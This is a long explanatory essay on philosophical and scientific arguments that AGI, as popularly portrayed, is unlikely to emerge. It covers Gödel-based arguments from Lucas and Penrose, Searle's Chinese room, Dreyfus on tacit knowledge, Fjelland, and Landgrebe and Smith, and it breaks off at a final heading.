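# Arguments that artificial general intelligence as popularly portrayed is unlikely to emerge

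## What kind of machine do these arguments say will not arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The name distinguishes it from narrow AI, which handles one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will succeed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists five works from 2019 to 2025 whose authors doubt that current methods can produce AGI. It contrasts these with a 2023 claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that existing language models are already AGI.

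In films, newspapers and a fair amount of technical writing, AGI means a single machine that has a humanlike mind, one day reaches human level, wants things for itself and then improves itself faster than people can follow. This picture combines five claims, and the doubters do not all doubt the same ones.

1. One general machine: a single system handles the whole range of tasks.
2. A mind like ours: the machine thinks in roughly the way people think, and perhaps has experiences as they do.
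3. A definite human level: at some moment the machine draws equal with people, and an observer could put a date to it.
4. Aims of its own: the machine pursues goals that nobody gave it.
5. Sudden self-improvement: having reached human level, the machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and the whole sequence takes little time.

Any of these could be true while others are false. For example, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which is thinking by processes comparable to a person's, from human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as a person does. Sorting a list illustrates the difference. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that two standard sorting procedures, bubble sort and merge sort, turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered list by different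 steps. Somebody who sees only the results cannot tell which procedure ran. A machine might likewise match people at every task by processes no brain uses.

AGI could also emerge without a definite moment of arrival. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere for AI, told Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) that a single event at which researchers tick a box and announce AGI was very unlikely. The same article describes a Microsoft Research paper that presented GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, as an early example of AGI while conceding that it had no inner desires. The paper clearly implies that a machine could be general without having aims of its own, whether or not GPT-4 was such a machine. Self-improvement might require only a system that is very good at AI research, even if it is poor at everything else.

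### Where the picture comes from

Much of the popular portrayal is old. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, goes back to Homer's *Iliad*, where golden attendants with minds and voices serve the smith-god Hephaestus. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a biological creature, but it set the pattern for stories in which a creation turns on its maker. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters, a story the *Terminator* films retell.

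Workshop participants also discussed why fictional machines so often have human shape. People take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need bodies on the screen. One exception is the machine in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), which is a distributed system with no body. An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the workshops, found that control and its loss were a recurring motif in films about AI.

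The British mathematician Alan Turing made the comparison with people precise in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a machine and a person, and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. His test is about conversation and leaves open what happens inside the machine, though it is easy to misread as a test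 for a humanlike mind.

The ideas of generality and explosive growth came soon after. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes a 1958 speech in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

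None of these writers used the term AGI. The earliest known use is in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take the place of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. His definition did not require them to copy the brain or be conscious.

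His usage did not catch on. The term spread through Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who around 2002 was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin, provisionally titled "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends to ask for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. He had passed over "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because it implied that existing systems were weak, even though Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess, and partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines really have minds. He was not wholly happy with "general" either, since in his view no real intelligence is totally general.

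Companies then added their own definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticises this standard for reducing scientific and social questions to economic ones. Wired reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also used the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), developers' definitions differ in ways that have commercial and regulatory consequences. Both of OpenAI's phrases describe performance and don't require a machine to have a humanlike mind or aims of its own, though readers who know the films may well assume it would.

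### Programs, and the systems that companies now build

Some arguments against AGI concern anything that runs a program, and others concern only the AI systems of the past few years.

A program is a list of instructions that a machine follows exactly. Turing explained the idea by describing a human clerk who has a book of rules, unlimited paper and no authority to depart from the rules. In a digital computer, a store replaces the paper and also holds the instructions. An executive unit performs single operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control keeps the operations in the right order. Some instructions make the machine repeat earlier steps until a condition holds, so a short list can direct a very long calculation.

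A Turing machine is a simplified mathematical version of the same idea. It consists of a tape of squares, as long as the calculation needs, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proposed a formal account of solving a problem by a method, and Turing proved that the two accounts cover the same problems. Later proposals were also equivalent, as Campero and colleagues recount, and what a Turing machine can compute became the usual definition of what is computable. The Church–Turing thesis is the further, philosophical claim that this definition covers everything anyone would intuitively call calculation.

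Speed aside, a single digital computer with enough storage and the right instructions can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states by fixed rules. Turing called such computers universal. Asking whether a digital machine could do something is therefore the same as asking whether some program could do it.

Engineers build a present-day AI system by writing a program for a neural network, which is a very large formula containing up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, so the engineers do not write out the system's rules by hand. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished network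 is still a program in Turing's sense, because every step is arithmetic on stored numbers, but its makers may be unable to explain how it reaches its answers. Turing wanted to allow for a machine that works even though its constructors, having used largely experimental methods, cannot satisfactorily describe its operation.

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "she boiled the kettle and made a pot of", a well-trained model gives "tea" a high probability. Software picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, building an answer one token at a time. After this initial training, developers train the model further on examples of good responses to instructions.

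Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no example answer to copy. The system makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing code that must pass certain tests. A scoring program, a person or another model rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. A company loads copies of that file onto many chips in its data centres, and each group of chips handles requests from many users at once. Each conversation is one of many separate runs of the same network, though it feels to the user like talking to one machine, and the weights usually stay fixed throughout. It is not obvious whether the "one machine" of the popular picture would be the file, a single run, or all the runs together.

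Some of the runs are agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as a web browser. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, the model's output specifies an action, and the software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The goal usually comes from a person's request, so an agent in this sense need not have aims of its own. People also still have to state the problem, choose the network's design and prepare the training data, according to an assessment reported in IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*. Machines would have to take over this work for self-improvement to run without people.

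### Four strengths of denial

The claim that AGI will not arrive comes in at least four strengths, from fairly mild to very strong. Campero and colleagues graded objections to consciousness in digital machines in a similar way. Some objections leave the possibility open, others make it improbable, and a few rule it out.

On the most sweeping view, AGI is impossible in principle. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has suggested with Stuart Hameroff that human cognition may depend on quantum phenomena unavailable to digital computers, according to an old Alignment Forum wiki entry on AGI scepticism. If so, no program could produce AGI on a digital computer, however large the computer or clever the programmer. This argument would not rule out a device that used the same physics as the brain.

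Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a weaker claim, that present methods will not produce artificial general intelligence. Campero and colleagues list him and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among researchers who argue that particular current algorithms lack something crucial to general intelligence or understanding. They note that one can conclude from such arguments either that every digital approach will have similar limits or that a different kind of program is needed. LeCun takes the second view, since he advocates other designs.

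Some people think AGI is possible but not in the popular form. One of them is Gubrud, who defined AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He predicted that real systems would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". This prediction rules out a humanlike mind and a definite point at which machines match humans, but not powerful general machines. Such machines worried him a great deal, and he took the possibility of runaway self-improvement seriously.

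The mildest argument disputes only when AGI will arrive. The Alignment Forum entry quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying in 2008 that "it might happen someday", though he doubted at the time that it would happen in the next couple of centuries.

Evidence against one of these positions doesn't necessarily weaken the others. If neuroscientists established that a computer could simulate everything in the brain that matters to thought, Penrose's objection would fail. But LeCun could still say that language models are the wrong program, and Gubrud could still say that engineers will build something less like a person. Hofstadter's 2008 view that finding the right program will take centuries could also still be correct.

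If a large language model came to do every intellectual task that people do, LeCun would be wrong about the method and Hofstadter about the date. Penrose would also be wrong, at least if his claim is about what computers can do. Gubrud's prediction could still be right, because the machine might work in a way completely unlike people and might have surpassed them at some tasks decades before matching them at others.

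Some objections of the strongest kind would hold even then, because they do not concern performance. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who follows a program's rules for answering Chinese messages and keeps up a conversation without understanding a word. He concluded that a computer running the program would not understand Chinese either. Searle assumes that the answers are good, so better answers from a machine do not count against his argument.

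A failure can also support some of these arguments more than others. If language models stopped improving, that would be good evidence for LeCun's argument but weak evidence for Penrose's, which covers all computer programs, including those nobody has written.

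## Does human thought include something no program can do?

To show that no program could do everything human thought does, a critic has to identify something people do and explain why following instructions could never produce it. The performance of present systems can't establish this, because the claim also covers programs nobody has written yet. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several candidates: recognising the truth of certain mathematical sentences, understanding language, exercising skills that nobody can put into words, and finding new uses for things.

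### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further sentences from them, all exact enough for a machine to check every step. The system is consistent if it never yields both a sentence and its denial. Gödel proved that for every consistent formal system F strong enough to handle adding and multiplying whole numbers, there is a true sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that F cannot prove.

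Gödel constructed the sentence G(F) by first giving every formula and every proof in F a code number. Statements about what F can prove then become statements about numbers, which F can express. This let him write G(F) so that it is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. Suppose F did prove G(F). F can check its own proofs, so it would also prove that this proof exists. That contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

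The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. With enough time and paper, someone could write the operations down as rules and the assumptions as axioms. Whatever the machine can produce as a truth of arithmetic is therefore a theorem of some formal system F.
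2. If F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, F cannot prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. A person can therefore do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same holds for any other machine that anyone puts forward as a model of the mind, so the mind is not a formal system.

One response is to add G(F) to the machine's axioms. Lucas agreed that engineers could do this, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to add each new Gödel sentence automatically doesn't help, because the enlarged system still follows a finite rule and so has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had remarked in 1950 that a person can triumph this way over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that he was asking whether mind and machine are the same, not which is superior.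 He admitted that the machine fails on a niggling question, but he thought a single difference was enough to show that they are not the same.

### Can people know that their own reasoning is consistent?

The weak point is the claim that a person can see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. But F cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G(F) (this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). So a person does better than the machine only if the person can establish that F is consistent.

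People can do this for some systems, or at least they are very confident that they can. Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence. But a machine that works from the standard axioms of set theory can prove that sentence too. To separate people from all machines, Lucas needs a person to do the same for the system that captures human mathematical ability, if there is one. That system might be as complicated as a brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that people may never understand it well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. That doesn't seem to solve the problem, because somebody would still have to be sure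 that the system was consistent.

People may also simply be inconsistent, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what it can prove. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that people give up a contradiction once they notice it, whereas a really inconsistent machine would accept any statement. His reply works for contradictions that people notice, but there could be one that nobody has found. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory had seemed like common sense before it turned out to be inconsistent. He thought that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. Even if they must, the assumption could be false, and a program could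 also assume its own consistency without proving it.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, he misses a truth that everybody else can state. Few people would infer that everybody else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) claims that a formal system can verify its own consistency after all. On this account, the formula in Gödel's second theorem is stronger than consistency requires. A system only needs to show that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction, as the mathematician David Hilbert wanted, and Peano arithmetic can supposedly show this about itself. If so, Lucas and Penrose are wrong that machines can't establish their own consistency. However, G(F) remains unprovable in F, so Lucas could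 still point to that sentence. The older reply, that people can't establish their own consistency either, seems to be a stronger objection to his argument.

### Penrose's attempt to close the gap

Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His new version does not require anyone to examine a formal system F and find it consistent. In it, a hypothetical mathematician reasons about F as follows.

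1. She supposes that F captures all her powers of mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So if she is F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F".
3. On this supposition she can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, yet on this supposition F′ should be able to prove whatever she can work out.
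5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F, and the reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers thought this much better than Lucas's argument, but he came to doubt that anybody can know beyond question that their own reasoning is sound. He showed that assuming they can leads to a contradiction, even without F. Let B(A) mean "the mathematician believes A", where believing something means being prepared to assert it as beyond doubt. Suppose that she accepts the consequences of her beliefs, knows what she believes, and is aware of both facts. Suppose also that she asserts not-B(false), meaning that she believes no contradiction. Gödel's method then gives a sentence G equivalent to not-B(G).

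- If she believed G, she would believe not-B(G), because the two are equivalent. She would also believe B(G), because she knows what she believes. So she would believe a contradiction.
- She can work this out. Since she is certain that she believes no contradiction, she concludes that she does not believe G.
- But "I do not believe G" is equivalent to G. She has therefore come to believe G, and with it a contradiction.

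Nothing in this derivation requires the mathematician to be a program. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may well be sound but cannot know it with certainty. Daryl McCullough, who had suggested the derivation to Chalmers, reached a similar conclusion in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995). In a passage quoted in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006), McCullough agrees that people cannot formalise their own reasoning and be sure that the result is consistent. He regards this as a limit on how well people can reason about their own reasoning, which gives them no advantage over computers.

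Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if the mathematician is certain only of sentences saying that a particular computation will never stop. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true sentences of this kind and no false ones. It can trust itself without contradiction because Chalmers's sentence G is not of this kind. No program could do what this reasoner does, since Turing proved that no program can settle in every case whether a computation will stop. So a mind beyond computation could consistently trust itself. Whether mathematicians have such minds remains open, and their mistakes give some reason for doubt. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody refuted it until 1890.

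Penrose answered that mistakes can be corrected, and that he was concerned with what people can perceive in principle. He granted that it might not seem unreasonable for actual mathematicians to be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he found it hard to see how they could then approach that ideal. The possibility that mathematicians are computational matters for AGI, because a machine that came as close to the ideal as they do would be as good at mathematics as they are. Penrose also thought it far-fetched that natural selection had given our remote ancestors an algorithm for subtle mathematics that played no part in their survival. Chalmers had already pointed out that the algorithm need not resemble a list of axioms and might be more like a neural network, with procedures too complicated for anyone to certify as sound.

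In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. The logician Koellner notes that Gödel, who was generally cautious, called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second possibility and so implicitly agreed with him. The theorem does not establish which possibility is true.

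If Penrose's argument were sound, it would damage much of the popular picture by defeating the claims that a digital machine could handle the full range of human tasks, have a mind like ours and match people. *Shadows of the Mind*, a London Review of Books review of Penrose's book, explains that in his view no computer could even simulate the human brain's relations between input and output, so computers would never pass the Turing test. Campero and colleagues distinguish objections about a system's inputs and outputs from objections about its algorithm or its physical make-up. Penrose's objection starts with inputs and outputs.

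Lucas's argument would defeat these three claims only on a very strict reading. He allowed that engineers could simulate any piece of human behaviour and that machines might do better than people in nearly all respects. A machine that could do everything except produce its own Gödel sentence would count as AGI by almost any definition. He even allowed that a very complicated construction of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would then not have called it a machine. Neither argument counts against the claims about aims or sudden self-improvement, since a system could presumably design a better one without establishing its own consistency.

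Gödel's theorem has other uses in the study of AI that don't assume people are exempt from it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for example, studies limits like those in Gödel's theorem and explicitly does not aim to separate AI from human reasoning.

Penrose thinks the mind depends on quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. Stanley Klein, one of the commentators on his book, objected that quantum effects on nerve cells would be hard to find because the brain is so warm and floppy. Penrose said he had motives for the proposal besides the Gödel argument, but Chalmers is probably right that readers who reject that argument have little reason to accept the proposal.

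### Performance without understanding

John Searle used the Chinese room to argue against what he called strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer is a mind" (Searle 1980, quoted in Fjelland 2020, *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*). The argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, since the person in the room answers well without understanding Chinese.

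Many critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the slips of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, follow them mentally, and still not understand Chinese. Others suggest putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols. Philosophers have not settled this dispute.

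If Searle is right, he refutes only the claim that the machine would understand and experience things as we do. A machine that understood nothing presumably would not literally want anything either, but it might still behave as if it did. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) lists the Chinese room and the Gödel argument among the ideas behind its conclusion that neural networks cannot become AGI at any scale. Neither seems to support that conclusion well, because Searle takes humanlike performance for granted, and any limit that Gödel's theorem places on neural networks also applies to the alternatives if they run as programs.

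### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader case that began with everyday competence. Fjelland recounts that the RAND Corporation, then an important centre of AI research, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964. The following year he submitted a critical report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and did not want it published, but after publication it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

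In the book, Dreyfus thought that the AI researchers of the time had adopted four assumptions without good evidence. They assumed that the brain works through discrete on-off operations, as a digital computer does, and that the mind applies rules to pieces of information. They also assumed that formal rules could express everything people know, and that the world consists of separate facts that each make sense on their own.

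A simple rule such as "stop at a red light" illustrates Dreyfus's objection to the assumption about formal rules. A driver may have to break the rule to let an ambulance through, so a programmer adds an exception, but that exception has its own exceptions, for instance when a child is crossing. People usually just see what matters in a situation. If they needed a rule to decide which rules matter, they would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. The assumption about separate facts has a similar problem. The philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose work Dreyfus had studied, argued that people have the concept of a hammer only because they grow up in a culture where they learn to handle hammers.

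Dreyfus also drew on the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot say. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and stays up by following a series of small curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it would not make them better cyclists.

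Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire skills. Beginners follow explicit rules, whereas experts rely largely on tacit knowledge. When experts try to explain what they do, they normally fall back to a lower level of skill. Designers of expert systems interviewed specialists such as doctors and turned their answers into rules for a program to follow, so the rules would leave out much of what made the specialists good.

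Dreyfus saw no need to suppose that the cyclist's brain unknowingly applies Polanyi's formula. Planets stay in orbit without solving the equations that describe their motion, and a skilled body might likewise move in a way that rules describe without consulting them. He thought that people develop such skills because they have bodies, grow up and take part in a culture. Since computers do none of this, he concluded that they could not acquire intelligence at all. If he were right, the claims about one general machine and a mind like ours would be false, and machines without intelligence would be unlikely to reach human level or improve themselves.

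### Do neural networks answer Dreyfus?

Neural networks learn skills without anyone writing the rules down. Nobody can list all the features that distinguish cats from dogs, but a network can learn the difference from examples, much as people do. Fjelland contrasts two game-playing programs, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. IBM's engineers programmed Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, to evaluate many possible positions. Expert Go players often judge a position by intuition and can say only that it has "good shape". DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 150,000 games between competent players and then had it play repeatedly against earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Fjelland, who sides with Dreyfus, accepts that AlphaGo shows computers can handle tacit knowledge.

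Language models have since learned much more of this unstated knowledge. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and never "an old little lovely house", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Models trained on ordinary text also get the order right. So a computer may be able to learn a skill even if nobody can explain how it's done. A network still runs on exact rules, but those rules specify arithmetic on its weights rather than how English works.

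This partly vindicates Dreyfus. He said that researchers would not get far by writing down what experts know, and the field made much of its later progress after it largely stopped trying to do so. But he also drew a broader conclusion about computers in general, which his criticism of explicit rules could not support.

Dreyfus answered this point in a new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Any set of examples fits many different patterns, so a neural network that learns from examples may not generalize from them in the way that people find sensible. He argued that a network would have to share human needs and emotions and have a body much like ours to pick the same patterns as people.

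This argument is better than the one about unstated rules, but it probably leaves out how much of human life gets into text. People write about what they need, what hurts and what they find relevant, and a model trained on billions of sentences can learn many of these judgements without sharing the needs behind them. The argument that a human body is necessary does not settle how reliably networks generalize from their examples in sensible ways, which is an empirical question.

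Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who spent decades encoding common sense as explicit statements, cited one of Oliver Sacks's patients, a woman with cerebral palsy who had been blind since birth and had never used her hands. Yet she was highly intelligent and well informed, largely through books that other people had read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with an inside and an outside, felt hunger and pain, and lived among people. He was right, so her case cannot show that a mind needs no body, but it does suggest that a mind can acquire a lot of general knowledge with far less bodily skill than the example of the hammer implies.

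Dreyfus's case still holds mainly as an argument that machines won't have minds like ours. A system that has never been hungry or embarrassed probably doesn't relate to food or to other people as humans do, even if it writes about them well. His case also holds for physical skills, such as nursing a frail patient, which a model cannot learn from text alone. But AGI as usually defined covers intellectual tasks, and for those he needs the stronger claim that thinking itself depends on bodily skill. The success of language models counts against that claim, though it does not refute it for every task.

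### Causes, context and judgement

Fjelland's revival of Dreyfus's argument depends on the claim that "computers are not in the world". He grants that AlphaGo has a sort of tacit knowledge. But he says this knowledge is confined to an idealised world of the kind mathematical science describes, while people live in a world of bodies, customs and other people.

One of Fjelland's two main reasons for thinking that this matters to intelligence concerns causes. Correlation is symmetric and causation is not, so correlations alone cannot distinguish a cause from its effect. To tell them apart, one has to change something and watch what happens. Fjelland follows *The Book of Why* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, who proposed a "mini-Turing test" of whether a machine can answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old child. They held that learning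 programs, including deep neural networks, still worked almost entirely by association, and they proposed giving the machine a model of reality. Fjelland objects that any model simplifies reality, and that computers cannot intervene in the world because they have no bodies.

That last step is doubtful. An agent repairing software can change one line, run the software again and compare the results. This is an intervention, and it follows the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which Fjelland quotes. People also learn about many causes without intervening. In Fjelland's example, researchers tested whether smoking causes lung cancer by comparing people who already had the disease with people who did not, rather than making one group take up smoking and waiting for decades. Most people today know that smoking causes cancer because somebody told them, and a language model has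 access to the same reports.

Fjelland also tested Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual Turing-test competition five times. He asked it whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not explain why, which Fjelland thought any child could do. Mitsuku relied largely on patterns and replies that its author had written by hand, so its failure is good evidence for Dreyfus's criticism of explicit rules but little evidence about systems that learn. Current language models can explain why the question is dumb. Fjelland also wrote that deep reinforcement learning had found few commercial applications, but companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train the models they sell.

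Fjelland's other main reason concerns understanding people. He borrows an example from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist treats a waiting room full of terrified patients, who all get worse despite his efforts. The office turns out to be in the Buchenwald concentration camp, and the patients are prisoners there. Someone who did not know where they were could not make sense of their condition from their brain chemistry. Fjelland is surely right about this, but the observer lacks a piece of information that a machine could have. He would say that people can also imagine themselves in the prisoners' place, because they too live in the world. A machine may well be unable to do this, and if so it lacks something that matters to a mind like ours, but it is less clear that it would also give worse advice.

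Fjelland says that AGI is impossible in principle, but his argument supports a weaker conclusion. He writes that computers will never have humanlike intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. Present computers do not meet this condition, but a program controlling a robot body that spends years among people might. If the argument were sound, it would show that machines in data centres cannot have minds like ours. It would also show that no such machine can be general, if enough intellectual tasks depend on living that kind of life.

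Fjelland also cites Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created Eliza, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished computing power, the ability to apply algorithms at tremendous speed, from human reason, which includes prudence (making the right decision in a concrete situation) and wisdom (seeing the whole). He held that neither prudence nor wisdom is algorithmic, so computing power could not replace them. If he was right, we can build neither a single machine with general intelligence nor one with a mind like ours.

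People recognise prudence at least partly by its results, and a learned program can make good decisions that nobody reduced to a procedure beforehand. Weizenbaum would therefore need a further reason why such a program could never be prudent. He also held that computers should not replace human reason, a claim that does not depend on what they can do. Someone might accept that a program could predict every sentence a good judge would pass and still want a human judge, who can answer for the decision.

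### New uses for things

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their argument concerns affordances, which are the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. For example, a camper who has lost the mallet may notice that a shoe will drive in a tent peg. No list of the uses of a shoe would be complete, because new uses keep appearing as people's goals and surroundings change. Nobody can deduce the new use from the old one either, because the fact that a shoe protects a foot does not imply that it will drive in a peg.

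On their account, an algorithm's designers decide what inputs it receives, what moves it can make and what counts as success, and it cannot step outside these limits to find a use the designers left out. Organisms can find such uses because they have to keep themselves alive. Their needs make some things matter to them, so they can notice when something unfamiliar would help. The three conclude that true AGI cannot be achieved in the present algorithmic framework.

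They are probably right that nobody can list every use in advance, but it does not follow that no algorithm can find a new one. Nobody can list every proof in arithmetic either, since there are infinitely many, yet a short program can keep producing proofs its author never thought of. A fixed set of basic moves can allow an unlimited number of results. The letters of the alphabet are enough to describe any use of a shoe that anyone will ever think of, and a robot's motors are enough to try many of them. Organisms also start with a limited set of senses and muscles. Without a list of uses, a system could propose one, test it and keep it if it worked.

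Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that blind search through so many possibilities would take far too long, and that the system needs some way to tell which are worth trying. This is a serious point, but it is about efficiency, and a language model can supply plausible guesses learned from human writing. If one of those guesses is to use a shoe as a mallet, that proves very little, because campers have written about doing so. A better test would be to give a robot unfamiliar objects and a problem nobody has written about, and let it experiment.

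If the argument were sound, it would count most directly against the claim that machines will have aims of their own, since it traces aims to the needs of living things. It would also defeat the claim that there will be one general machine, because such a machine would have to handle new situations as people do. It would probably defeat the claim of sudden self-improvement too, to the extent that designing better AI requires ideas from outside the space that the designers fixed. But a program can still find uses that no one can list in advance, and it does not need its own reasons for wanting a tent to stay up to discover that a shoe will drive in the peg. Only the point about aims therefore keeps much of its force, and whether AI agents could acquire aims in some other way is a separate question.

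## Can human intelligence be modelled mathematically?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also think that AGI is impossible, but as strict materialists they do not credit people with powers beyond physics. They hold that nobody will ever obtain a mathematical model of human intelligence good enough for a computer to run. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Landgrebe was at the German company Cognotekt when they published an early version of the argument in 2019. The full version is in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates it and answers objections. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

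1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that one stretch of their history can mislead about what comes next.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
5. No computer will therefore reproduce human intelligence.

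Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" for systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. Language is an example, since speakers keep inventing words and finding new uses for old ones. A mechanical clock with hundreds of parts is complicated but not complex in this sense, because a few equations describe it almost exactly. Landgrebe and Smith call this kind of system a logic system.

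Faster computers would not help, because the difficulty is in creating the model, not running it. Partial models are possible, and Landgrebe and Smith count large language models among them because, for instance, they model mostly correct syntax. They also think narrow AI is useful. But if they are right, no machine will handle the full range of human tasks or reach human level, so the popular picture is wrong whether or not sudden self-improvement is possible.

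### One history and all possible histories

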